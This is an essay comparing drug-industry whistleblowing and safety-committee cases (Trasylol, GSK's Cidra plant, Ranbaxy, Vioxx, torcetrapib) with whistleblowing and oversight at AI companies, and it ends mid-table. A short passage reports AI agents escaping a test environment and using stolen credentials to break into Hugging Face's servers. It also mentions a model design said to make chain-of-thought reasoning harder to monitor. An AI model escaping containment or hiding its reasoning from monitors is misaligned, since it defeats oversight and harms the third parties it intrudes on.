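Surgeons used Bayer's drug Trasylol (aprotinin) to reduce bleeding during heart operations. In January 2006 a study linked it to kidney failure, heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA scheduled an advisory committee meeting for 21 September. Bayer had meanwhile hired i3 Drug Safety, a research firm, to examine hospital records of about 67,000 patients. The firm's preliminary report, which reached Bayer a week before the meeting, suggested that Trasylol raised the risk of death, kidney damage, heart failure and stroke.

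Bayer's representatives did not mention the study to the committee, which backed the drug's continued use. Alexander Walker, a Harvard epidemiologist who had worked on the study for i3, then told the FDA about it. Bayer admitted the study's existence to the agency within a week of the meeting, and on 29 September the FDA published a warning to doctors. Bayer called its silence a mistake and said the findings were preliminary.

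Walker succeeded in days where Dong had needed years, partly because the FDA was already deciding what to do about Trasylol and had power over Bayer. Its staff only had to ask Bayer for a report they now knew existed, and could do so without accepting Walker's interpretation of the data. Bayer would also have found it hard to justify suing Walker publicly, since it soon conceded that it should itself have told the agency. Dong, by contrast, had to publish to reach the doctors who chose between thyroid drugs, and her contract blocked publication. Olivieri told regulators, but Apotex was already giving them its own reading of the data, and there was no missing document for them to demand.

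Walker's disclosure got the evidence to the FDA quickly, but it did not settle whether Trasylol was harming patients. Surgeons may have given the drug to sicker patients, which would have made it look worse than it was. The FDA narrowed the drug's approved use in December 2006, and Bayer suspended sales only in November 2007, after researchers in Canada halted a trial of 2,331 high-risk patients. In that trial, 6.0% of patients on Trasylol died within 30 days, against about 4% on each of two older drugs. Canadian and European regulators later found weaknesses in the trial and allowed limited use again.

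### New rules for journals and universities

In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors said they would not publish studies done under terms that gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it block publication. Researchers could now tell a sponsor that a veto would keep even favourable results out of the leading journals. But editors can enforce such a rule only on papers they receive, so a company could still bury a study by preventing its submission.

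Universities could refuse clauses that silenced researchers before a study began. In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals adopted common rules against contracts that stop researchers from telling patients about risks. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) surveyed research administrators at 107 US medical schools. More than 85% said they would reject a clause that let the sponsor decide whether to publish, but half would let the sponsor draft the paper, and 41% would let the sponsor bar researchers from sharing data with third parties after the trial. University rules also did not bind commercial research firms such as Walker's.

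### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees of frontier AI companies have no university to refuse a contract clause on their behalf. OpenAI imposed its strictest terms when people left. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes exit agreements that permanently barred former staff from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). The practice appears to date from 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed.

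People who signed the agreement had to keep it secret, which protected its other terms because they could not warn colleagues or complain to a journalist. The secrecy broke down after Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety, left in April 2024 without signing. He risked losing shares worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth. He said in an online comment on 11 May that he had refused to sign, and Vox published an investigation six days later.

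OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly apologised and said he had not known of the threat to equity, though Vox reported that senior leaders including Altman had approved it. The company told former staff that it had never cancelled vested shares and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit terms and released people who had already signed it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Anthropic also dropped similar terms from its severance agreements.

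The change let former employees give opinions but not necessarily disclose facts. Kokotajlo noted he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found few specifics in their charges. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in an accompanying newspaper interview was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Confidentiality agreements may have kept the signatories from giving more detail, or the signatories may have had little more to tell, and outsiders could not find out which.

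The new terms also did not affect who approves research for publication. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's view that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. OpenAI has denied suppressing research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that a spokesperson answered a later complaint by saying the company had expanded its economic research.

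Written protection still varies between companies. AIWI cites an index published in January 2026 that scored companies out of 10 on whether they say that such agreements cannot block safety warnings. Anthropic scored 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation and recognises a right to report to government agencies, which do not include independent evaluators such as METR.

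### The dismissals of October 2026

That gap became important in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

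Both men also studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. On 1 September *The Information* published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that was said to make this reasoning less visible. OpenAI reportedly investigated the article as a possible leak. On 1 October it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

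OpenAI said three employees it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, 2026). A week later, it spoke of a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not give details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

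Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of 22 October on the dismissals. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. In September, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had set messages to Greenblatt to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

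The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they were the source for the article in *The Information*, and say it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that cannot be monitored. They believe that all their outside contacts fell within their jobs. They say that Korbak tried to follow policies OpenAI was still writing during the investigation, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

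Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the reason in her case was her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it did not punish criticism. Korbak wrote publicly on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and he kept his job for almost three more weeks. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing AI development, and the company did not dismiss them all. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security, since police had recently arrested an employee accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But OpenAI has not publicly identified the information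 involved or the rule each person broke, so outsiders cannot test its case. The letter is more specific, but it comes from people defending their reputations, and it does not mention Signal.

It remains unknown what the messages to Greenblatt contained, whether he or METR received anything they were not entitled to see, and whether OpenAI's written rules prohibited it at the time. The use of disappearing messages makes these questions harder to answer. It hurts the researchers most if they did nothing wrong, because the deleted messages would have been the best evidence of that.

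Even a justified dismissal can silence other staff if they cannot tell what it was for. An OpenAI employee who reads both accounts still does not know whether she may answer an evaluator's question about a model's design. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Doing so would also help the company, because it could cite the rule when someone broke it.

### What a contract should keep secret and what it should let through

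An AI company has good reasons to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training methods, its customers' data and any unfixed security holes. It should also withhold instructions for dangerous acts, such as a working pathogen recipe that a model wrote during testing. Publishing these could cause the harm that safety staff want to prevent.

An AI company has a much weaker claim to secrecy over a model's failed safety test, a safeguard that does not work or an error in a published safety report than over its trade secrets. The Astra article shows why the line can be hard to draw, because a new design may be both a trade secret and the reason a model is harder to monitor. The company could still disclose how much less reliable monitoring has become without explaining how the design works. An evaluator who needs the design to check that claim can receive it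 in confidence. Drug companies already give the FDA manufacturing details that their competitors do not see.

A contract can allow for this by naming who may receive a warning. Such a clause might read:

> Nothing in this agreement prevents the employee from giving [named recipient] information that the employee reasonably believes shows a serious safety risk. The employee does not need permission and does not have to notify the company first. The company will not dismiss or sue the employee, or withhold pay or shares, because of such a disclosure. This clause remains in force after the employee leaves.

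The recipient could be a government agency, an evaluator or a board committee. Whistleblower laws already protect some reports to government regardless of what a contract says, so the clause matters most for reports to evaluators and board committees. An evaluator does not sign the employment contract, so the company needs a separate agreement that requires the evaluator to protect technical secrets but allows it to report the risk. The company should also provide a secure channel that keeps a copy of each message where neither side can delete it. If Korbak and his colleagues had used such a channel, an independent investigator could have read what they sent.

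Permission to share her findings with named recipients would not have been enough for Dong, who needed to reach every doctor who prescribed thyroid drugs. Contracts for research meant for the public also need a deadline, such as 60 days for the company to object to the publication of specific secrets, after which the author may publish the rest.

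## Reporting a concern to managers, compliance staff and the board

Confidentiality clauses don't stop employees from telling their own managers about a danger. Most people go to their manager first, and this can be the fastest way to fix a problem, since a manager may halt a production line the same afternoon. Cheryl Eckard at GSK and Dinesh Thakur at the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy both raised their concerns inside their companies before talking to the FDA. Both cases led to guilty pleas, which confirm the core of what they reported.

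### Cheryl Eckard and the Cidra plant

GSK's factory at Cidra, Puerto Rico, made about 20 drugs worth $5.5 billion a year, including Paxil and the diabetes drug Avandia. In July 2002 the FDA sent the plant a warning letter about contaminated ointment and other failures. The agency also told GSK it would not approve two new products, the diabetes drug Avandamet and the antibiotic Factive, until it had reinspected the plant. GSK promised to tell the FDA immediately if the company found anything that could endanger the public.

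In August GSK sent Eckard, a manager in global quality assurance, to lead a team of about 100 people to fix the plant. The most detailed account of what followed is Getnick Law's *Third Amended Complaint* (2015), from the lawsuit she later brought, which never went to trial. According to the complaint, she asked the plant's own quality assurance manager what the FDA had missed. On 14 August she learned that customers had reported at least seven cases that year of different tablets in the same bottle, and that staff had found nine similar mix-ups inside the plant. Cidra had nevertheless told the FDA that the reported mix-ups could not have happened there. It had also let 283 investigations of manufacturing faults run past their 30-day limit.

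Eckard phoned Steve Plating, GSK's vice president for quality in North America, right after the meeting. She recommended that GSK stop shipments, halt production for two weeks and tell the FDA about the mix-ups. The next day she told Janice Whitaker, the senior vice president for global quality, and in September she spoke to David Pulman, who ran manufacturing in North America. Eckard had no authority to stop production or report to the FDA, but Whitaker and Pulman did. The complaint says they took none of the steps she recommended. The FDA approved Avandamet in October.

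Cidra's managers then asked to run the repair work themselves. Adalberto Ramirez, who was in charge of making and packing tablets, took over and sent progress reports to Eckard. In February 2003 she learned that his reports were false and that the repair teams had disbanded soon after the October approval. She told Plating and her immediate boss. An internal audit that month, in which she took part, found that serious problems continued. On 2 April she sent seven managers a memo on the plant's main risks, but none of them replied.

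In May GSK made Eckard redundant. She had volunteered for a redundancy package in March, when she was demoralised, but had changed her mind. GSK said it was downsizing and denies retaliation. In July she phoned the chief executive and the general counsel, and neither would speak to her. (City A.M.'s *GSK whistleblower tried to spill the beans to boss in 2003* reports that GSK later declined to say whether the chief executive knew of the call.) A secretary in the US legal department referred her to compliance, which took her report in mid-July.

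Her lawyer, Neil Getnick, said in an interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Neil Getnick Takes Down Glaxo* (2010), that she heard nothing more until late August. On 27 August she went through her concerns again with the compliance team by phone. She concluded that the team had too little power to change anything, and called the FDA's San Juan office the same day. Her lawyers said in a press release, reposted as PharmaGossip's *Cheryl Eckard* (2010), that the compliance department treated her complaints as unsubstantiated.

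GSK already had evidence that she was right. In August 2002 she had asked the plant to analyse the mix-ups, and it finished in May 2003, the month she lost her job. The analysis traced most of them to one tablet-making area, where staff reused drums without cleaning them properly. According to the complaint, GSK did not tell the FDA.

Eckard had spent a year trying to persuade her employer before she called the FDA. The FDA searched the plant about two months later, and in 2005 it seized stocks of Avandamet and Paxil CR, a slow-release version of Paxil. In October 2010 a GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to selling adulterated drugs. The Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million* reports a criminal penalty of $150 million and a civil settlement of $600 million. Eckard received about $96 million, or 22% of the federal part of the civil settlement.

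The charges left out her allegation that people at the plant had diverted rejected pills to the black market. GSK had investigated that allegation and dropped it for lack of evidence. GSK says the faulty drugs harmed no one, and the US Attorney whose office brought the case found no evidence of harm.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a tablet can't be examined once a patient has swallowed it. Eckard told CBS News' *Glaxo Whistle-Blower Lawsuit* about an eight-year-old boy whose 10 mg Paxil tablets were normally yellow but one month were pink, the colour of the 25 mg Paxil CR tablet. His grandmother said he had been very sick. GSK told the FDA that a mix-up at Cidra was "extremely unlikely" and that the boy had suffered no adverse reaction.

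### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy's invented data

Thakur's findings reached more senior people than Eckard's did, and reached them faster. In August 2004 Ranbaxy learned that World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors had found identical results for different patients in tests of its HIV drugs run by a contractor, Vimta. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) reports that Rajinder Kumar, who had joined Ranbaxy two months earlier as head of research, then told Thakur to check the data behind every drug in every market. Thakur, an engineer who managed the company's research information, assigned each of his project managers a region. They compared Ranbaxy's manufacturing records with what the company had told regulators.

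Some colleagues already knew what they would find. ThePrint reports that a regulatory affairs official told Thakur that "everyone knows". When Thakur asked whether he had raised it with management, the official replied, "What for?" The official disputes Thakur's version of the conversation.

After ten days the team had enough for Kumar to write a four-page report to the chief executive, Brian Tempest. Ranbaxy had sold 163 products in Brazil since 2000 and had fully and accurately tested only eight of them. Kumar added that some of the problems had been apparent for over a year and that he could find no sign of anyone trying to resolve them. Tempest assured him that the company would do the right thing.

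Kumar then took the findings to the scientific committee of Ranbaxy's board. The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019) dates the meeting to 14 October 2004. Five members attended, including Tempest and the board's chairman. Kumar's slides reported fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators, and said he would resign unless he got full authority to do so. Only one director seemed surprised. Kumar resigned within two days. Business Standard gives later dates for the meeting and his departure, and reports Thakur's claim that Kumar was told to destroy the evidence.

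In November Ranbaxy took the seven HIV drugs that Vimta had tested off the WHO's approved list and promised to retest them. Some AIDS campaigners praised the company. But according to Eban, its executives had decided to disclose nothing else, so outsiders could believe that one bad contractor was to blame.

Kumar's departure left Thakur without a protector. About three months after the board presentation, internal auditors arrived in his department for what they called a routine review and stayed for ten weeks. In late April 2005 the company accused him of looking at pornography on his office computer. Thakur says he gave Ranbaxy proof that its IT department had planted the evidence. He resigned eight months after Kumar had given him the assignment. That August he began writing to regulators under a false name.

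In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million, of which Thakur received more than $48 million. Prosecutors charged no executives. Ranbaxy's former owners had sold their stake to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo in 2008, and BioSpace's *Ranbaxy Laboratories Owners 'Deliberately Buried' Information From Daiichi Sankyo* reports that arbitrators ordered them to pay Daiichi Sankyo $525 million for hiding information during the sale. The dispute stemmed from the 2004 internal report.

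### Where the two reports stopped

Eckard reported her concerns to the people responsible for the plant's quality and output. That is sensible for most problems, because they know the plant and can act at once. But an honest reply would have endangered the approval of Avandamet and exposed failures in their own departments. She infers that concern for the approval was one reason they did nothing.

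Stopping shipments, as she advised, could also have left some patients without medicine, because the plant made 20 drugs. If Whitaker had written that GSK would keep the plant open for this reason and tell the FDA about the mix-ups, others could have judged the decision to override her. The complaint describes no such decision. Instead, the plant suppressed her concern by continuing to assure the FDA that the mix-ups customers reported had happened elsewhere.

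GSK had 15 days to reply to the FDA's warning letter and three working days to tell the agency about a reported mix-up, but its managers had no deadline for answering a memo from an employee like Eckard. Eckard told CBS News that after her first call to Plating she went back to work and waited for news that the shipments had stopped. A written refusal that week would have given her a document to show when she took her concern to the next level, and would have recorded which manager made the decision.

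GSK's board may never have heard of Eckard's concerns. None of the seven people who received the April memo sat on the board, and the chief executive did not take her call. If directors had asked about Cidra, the answer would probably have come from the managers whose work she was criticising. Eckard's experience suggests that answer might have been unreliable. She was a specialist who visited the plant regularly, and Ramirez's progress reports still misled her for months.

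Ranbaxy's directors, by contrast, heard the accusation directly from Kumar. This did not help, because the chief executive who was answerable for the fraud sat on the committee. The directors also had no staff of their own, so once Kumar resigned, they depended on management to tell them whether the problem was solved. They could have hired an outside laboratory to retest a sample of the drugs, which would have shown whether Kumar was right without requiring them to take his side.

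### How often internal reports fail

Eckard and Thakur are famous because their companies ignored them. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) covers a larger group of people who sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. Eckard and Thakur used the same law, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. With help from Justice Department officials, the researchers identified 17 cases that drug companies had settled between 2001 and early 2009. They interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers in those cases, including 22 who had worked for the company they sued. Most of the cases concerned prices, kickbacks or the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses, but a few involved concealed side effects.

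Of the 22 insiders, 18 first tried to fix the problem by talking to their superiors, filing an internal complaint or both. Twelve said their company dismissed their concerns and told them to follow instructions. Four said their company assured them the practice was legal. Eighteen said their company pressured them. Five lost their jobs, five said their company had blacklisted them, and four described inducements such as money or a promotion. Only two of the 22 still worked in the drug industry after the settlement. The four outsiders reported no such trouble.

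Complaining internally also made it harder to stay anonymous later. Courts keep this kind of lawsuit secret at first, but managers who remembered an earlier complaint could easily guess who had sued.

The sample cannot show how often internal reports fail, because it includes only people who sued and won money. Employees whose managers acted on their concerns had no reason to sue, so the study's figures would be the same whether drug companies had fixed ten problems or ten thousand for every one of these 18 complaints. Successful reports also rarely leave a public trace, because a company has no reason to announce a problem it fixed quietly. Selection may also make the whistleblowers' experience look better than it usually is, since people who sued and lost went through similar strain without a payment.

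Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that people may misremember events or present themselves in a good light. All 26 said that money had not motivated them. Drug and Device Law's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010), a hostile blog post, dismissed the study as a summary of conversations. The study is still useful evidence against defence lawyers' common complaint that large rewards tempt employees to bypass their company and go straight to the government. Most of these insiders went to the company first, and only six of the 26 had set out to file this kind of lawsuit.

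A company can also invite reports without persuading staff that it wants them. Getnick, Eckard's lawyer, told Corporate Crime Reporter about another client, George Couto of Bayer, whose case was about drug prices. Couto attended compliance training where staff watched a video of the company's president asking them to bring problems directly to him. They laughed so loudly that someone had to stop the tape. Couto reported a fraud to his supervisor the next day, and nothing happened.

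### Reporting policies at AI companies

An employee at a frontier AI company who finds a dangerous flaw in a model faces the same choice of whom to tell. If her company publishes its policy on reporting concerns, then before speaking up she can check whether it allows anonymous reports, who will investigate, when she will get an answer, and whether she can appeal or go to the board. Outsiders can also read the policy and compare it with those of other companies.

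At the start of 2026, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it in full. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies, so outsiders could not compare their rules on investigators, deadlines or appeals with OpenAI's. Transformer reported in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered when it asked in late 2025 whether they would publish a policy.

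OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, and expanded it in January 2026. Staff can also report concerns anonymously through a 24-hour telephone line. Anonymity offers less protection in a small team, where a manager may be able to tell who wrote a report from its contents, much as drug company managers guessed who had sued them.

The weakest part of OpenAI's arrangements is who handles a report. According to Transformer, reports go through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company if the concern led to a lawsuit. AIWI found it unclear how separate the reporting process is from lawyers, personnel staff and executives. It also found no assurance that OpenAI would not use attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, to withhold an investigation's findings from a court. It warned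 that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, so an employee might not be able to enforce it.

By its own account, GSK also had a confidential hotline, a compliance department and a ban on retaliation. A company can therefore meet most of a checklist and still fail to answer an employee like Eckard.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic risk. The company must give whoever files a report monthly updates. Officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, though any of them accused in a report does not receive that report. Under a rule like this, GSK's directors would have learned of Eckard's warning by the end of 2002.

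But the law lets management run the investigation and give monthly updates that report only that the inquiry continues. The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices that a safeguard has stopped working may have to rely on company policy, which most of these companies don't let people read until they are hired.

AIWI has campaigned for all the companies to publish their policies, with support from Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

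Koch also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not committed to this by late 2025. Such figures could show how often a company fixes a problem after an employee reports it, which Kesselheim and colleagues could not show. The number of reports would mean little by itself, since a company might receive few because it has few problems or because its staff are afraid. It would be more useful to know how long employees waited for an answer, how many reports led to a change, and how many of the employees who reported still worked there a year later.

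## Independent committees that can stop a trial or a launch

Eckard and Kumar could only advise their companies to stop, and the managers who heard them had their own reasons to continue. In a drug trial, the data monitoring committee guards against this conflict because its outside members see the results before the company does.

### How a data monitoring committee works

The drug company appoints the committee and pays its members, typically three to seven people who take no part in running the trial. Most are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. The committee and the company agree on a charter, preferably before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out who may attend meetings, when the committee will look at the results, the thresholds at which it should consider stopping the trial, and who at the company will receive its recommendation.

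A statistician outside the company's trial team unblinds the data by matching each patient to the treatment they received, and prepares two reports for each meeting. The open report covers matters the company may know about, such as how quickly patients are joining. The closed report compares the treatment groups. A sample closed report from the University of Wisconsin (2012) has chapters on adverse events, laboratory measures such as liver function tests, and vital signs.

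Company representatives can attend the discussion of the open report but should leave before the committee turns to the closed one. The members then recommend continuing the trial, changing it (by dropping the highest dose, for example) or stopping it. When they recommend continuing, they normally give no reasons, because even a hint about the results could change how doctors treat their patients.

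The company makes the final decision. If it rejected a recommendation to stop, it would have to defend the decision to the ethics boards that oversee the trial and to the regulator, which can halt the trial on its own authority.

### Why early results need a higher threshold

Committees usually look at the results several times, and each look is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. Statisticians divide the difference between two groups by the variation that chance alone would typically produce, and call the result *z*. If the groups are the same size, with *a* deaths in one and *b* in the other, *z* is roughly (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*).

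Researchers who analyse a trial only once usually call a result statistically significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time if the drug does nothing. A committee that applied the same threshold at each of five analyses would get at least one false alarm about 14% of the time.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls as the data accumulate. For *K* equally spaced looks, the threshold at look *k* is

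*z* = *C* × √(*K*/*k*),

where *C* is a constant that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. For five looks, *C* is about 2.04.

| Look | Share of data collected | Threshold for *z* | Probability of a gap this large by chance at that look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.04 |

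Suppose researchers expect 500 deaths in a trial and the committee checks the results after every 100. The boundary is then a gap of about 46 deaths between the two groups at every check. That is a split of 73 to 27 after the first 100 deaths, which chance would almost never produce, and a much less lopsided 273 to 227 after all 500.

These thresholds suit a drug that seems to work. If the committee waits for more proof of a benefit, patients in the comparison group go without the drug for longer, but doctors get a reliable answer. If the drug seems to harm people, waiting for more proof puts patients in the trial at further risk, and nobody needs near-certainty to avoid an unproven medicine. Committees therefore usually accept weaker evidence to stop for harm. Many charters still set the same boundary for benefit and harm, but members treat it as a guide and can act before the data reach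 it.

The organisers of CAST, a 1980s trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat, at first planned to test only whether the drugs helped. The monitoring committee added a threshold for harm, and in 1989 the researchers stopped two of the drugs because more patients were dying on them than on placebo.

Stopping a trial too readily also has a downside. In December 2004 the organisers of ADAPT, an Alzheimer's prevention trial, halted it after a different trial linked Celebrex, one of the drugs ADAPT was testing, to heart problems. The cardiologist Nissen (2006) argued in the paper *ADAPT* that the early end left data nobody could reliably interpret.

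### Torcetrapib: a decision in one day

Pfizer's experimental drug torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and the company hoped it would prevent heart attacks. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), 7,533 patients in Pfizer's main trial received torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and 7,534 received atorvastatin with a placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

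Every month, a committee of outside scientists reviewed results that Pfizer's staff could not see. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that the committee formally told Pfizer in early November 2006 that there was no reason to stop the trial. On 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments for heart disease in decades.

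The committee phoned the next evening to recommend stopping. By then 82 patients had died on torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) describes what followed. Pfizer's chief scientist heard the news at 7 a.m. on Saturday, senior executives were on a conference call by 8, and in less than three hours they decided to end the trial. The company told the FDA at 4 p.m., according to Patient Care Online. That afternoon it began contacting the hospitals and clinics involved, and shortly after 9 p.m. it announced that it had abandoned the drug, on which it had spent nearly $1 billion.

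The death counts give a *z* of about 2.7 (31 divided by the square root of 133). The median patient had been in the trial for 550 days, about a third of the planned time. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary would be around 3.5 then, so a committee that required evidence of harm to be as strong as evidence of benefit might have let the trial continue. This comparison is rough because it uses time to estimate how much data the trial had produced.

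Pfizer deserves credit for its speed, but the circumstances made the decision easier. Deaths are hard to explain away, and the comparison group took a placebo, so nobody could argue that a protective rival drug accounted for the difference in deaths. Pfizer's scientists also had no time to develop a theory about the numbers. Torcetrapib was not yet on sale, so the company had no revenue from it to protect.

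### The VIGOR committee

Merck's VIGOR trial lacked most of these advantages. It had no placebo group, and Vioxx had already been on sale for five months when the monitoring committee first met. NPR's *Timeline* (2007) describes the committee's meetings. In October 1999 its five members learned that Vioxx patients had fewer ulcers and less bleeding, as Merck had hoped. In November they discussed heart risks. Of about 4,000 patients in each group, 79 on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. According to the minutes, "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small". The committee voted to continue the trial and to meet again in a month.

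The numbers were large enough to give a *z* of about 3.5, which is stronger evidence of a real difference than the torcetrapib committee had when it stopped its trial. The comparison is imperfect because the VIGOR figure combined deaths with other events, and because a committee that examines many kinds of harm will sometimes find a large gap by chance. But in December the risk on Vioxx was still twice as high, and the VIGOR committee again voted to continue.

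Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue* (2006) quotes a later statement in which the committee said it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing the problems, naproxen was preventing them, or both. The uncertainty was real, but it was a poor reason to leave patients' treatment unchanged, since those on Vioxx were worse off either way. Three outside experts interviewed by NPR thought the committee should have stopped the trial, though they were judging in hindsight. Without stopping the trial, the committee could have recommended removing the patients at greatest risk, those who had a medical reason to take aspirin.

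The committee did ask Merck to plan an analysis of the heart results before the trial ended. Merck wanted to wait and combine them with data from other trials, but the committee's chair, Michael Weinblatt, a Boston rheumatologist, insisted. In February 2000 he and Merck agreed to count only events reported by the 10th of that month, at least a month before the last patient left the trial. This cut-off excluded the three heart attacks later missing from the published paper. Thomas Schnitzer told Pharm Exec that the committee set the date, but NPR reported that Merck proposed it and Weinblatt accepted. Either way, the date was chosen when the trial was nearly over, which gives little support to the authors' defence that it was "prespecified".

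Weinblatt also had money at stake. On 7 February he reported that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. On 6 March, while some patients were still taking the trial drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck on Vioxx for 12 days over two years, at $5,000 a day. He said that he had always used his independent medical judgement and that the committee had finished its work by the time he took the contract. Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the committee, then found from his records that he had done so in the summer of 1999.

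No one can know whether money influenced the votes. Weinblatt pressed Merck for an analysis it did not want, which counts in his favour. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes, which is harder to defend. A lawyer for Merck said she did not stifle discussion, but members had no chance to discuss Merck's drug without her there.

The committee's confidentiality also meant that doctors already prescribing Vioxx in late 1999, and their patients, did not know what the committee had seen. This situation was unusual. Confidentiality protects the experiment, and in a normal trial few people outside it take the drug. At the Senate Finance Committee's 2004 hearing, the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty said that the FDA might not have approved Vioxx without further studies if it had known in May 1999 what VIGOR showed that December.

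The VIGOR committee was responsible only for VIGOR, and one of Merck's placebo-controlled trials in elderly people, Protocol 078, had no monitoring committee at all. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that Merck revealed this after the FDA raised questions about its safety data in December 2001.

### A named person responsible for safety

A monitoring committee disbands when its trial ends. For medicines on sale, European Union law requires every company licensed to sell a medicine there to make one person responsible for monitoring safety. This "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" must live and work in the EU. They set up and maintain the company's system for collecting and assessing reports of side effects, and regulators must be able to reach them or a deputy at any hour. The company must give them enough authority to influence how the system works.

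The company chooses and pays the qualified person, so they are not independent, and they cannot withdraw a drug from sale. But regulators know whom to call with questions, and a company cannot easily claim that a warning got lost between departments, as Eckard's did at GSK.

People assigned to monitor safety may still not see all the evidence. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that inspectors had found about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme that Roche had never assessed as possible side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths, although many of these patients may have died of their illnesses.

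### Safety committees at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have bodies that review a model before release. The table compares these bodies, as the companies described them in their 2025 safety frameworks and governance statements, with a drug trial's committee.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | The drug company, from outside its staff | Results for each group, from a separate statistician | Recommends; the company decides, but a regulator can intervene |
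| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, from its own staff | Staff reports on the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards | Recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides |
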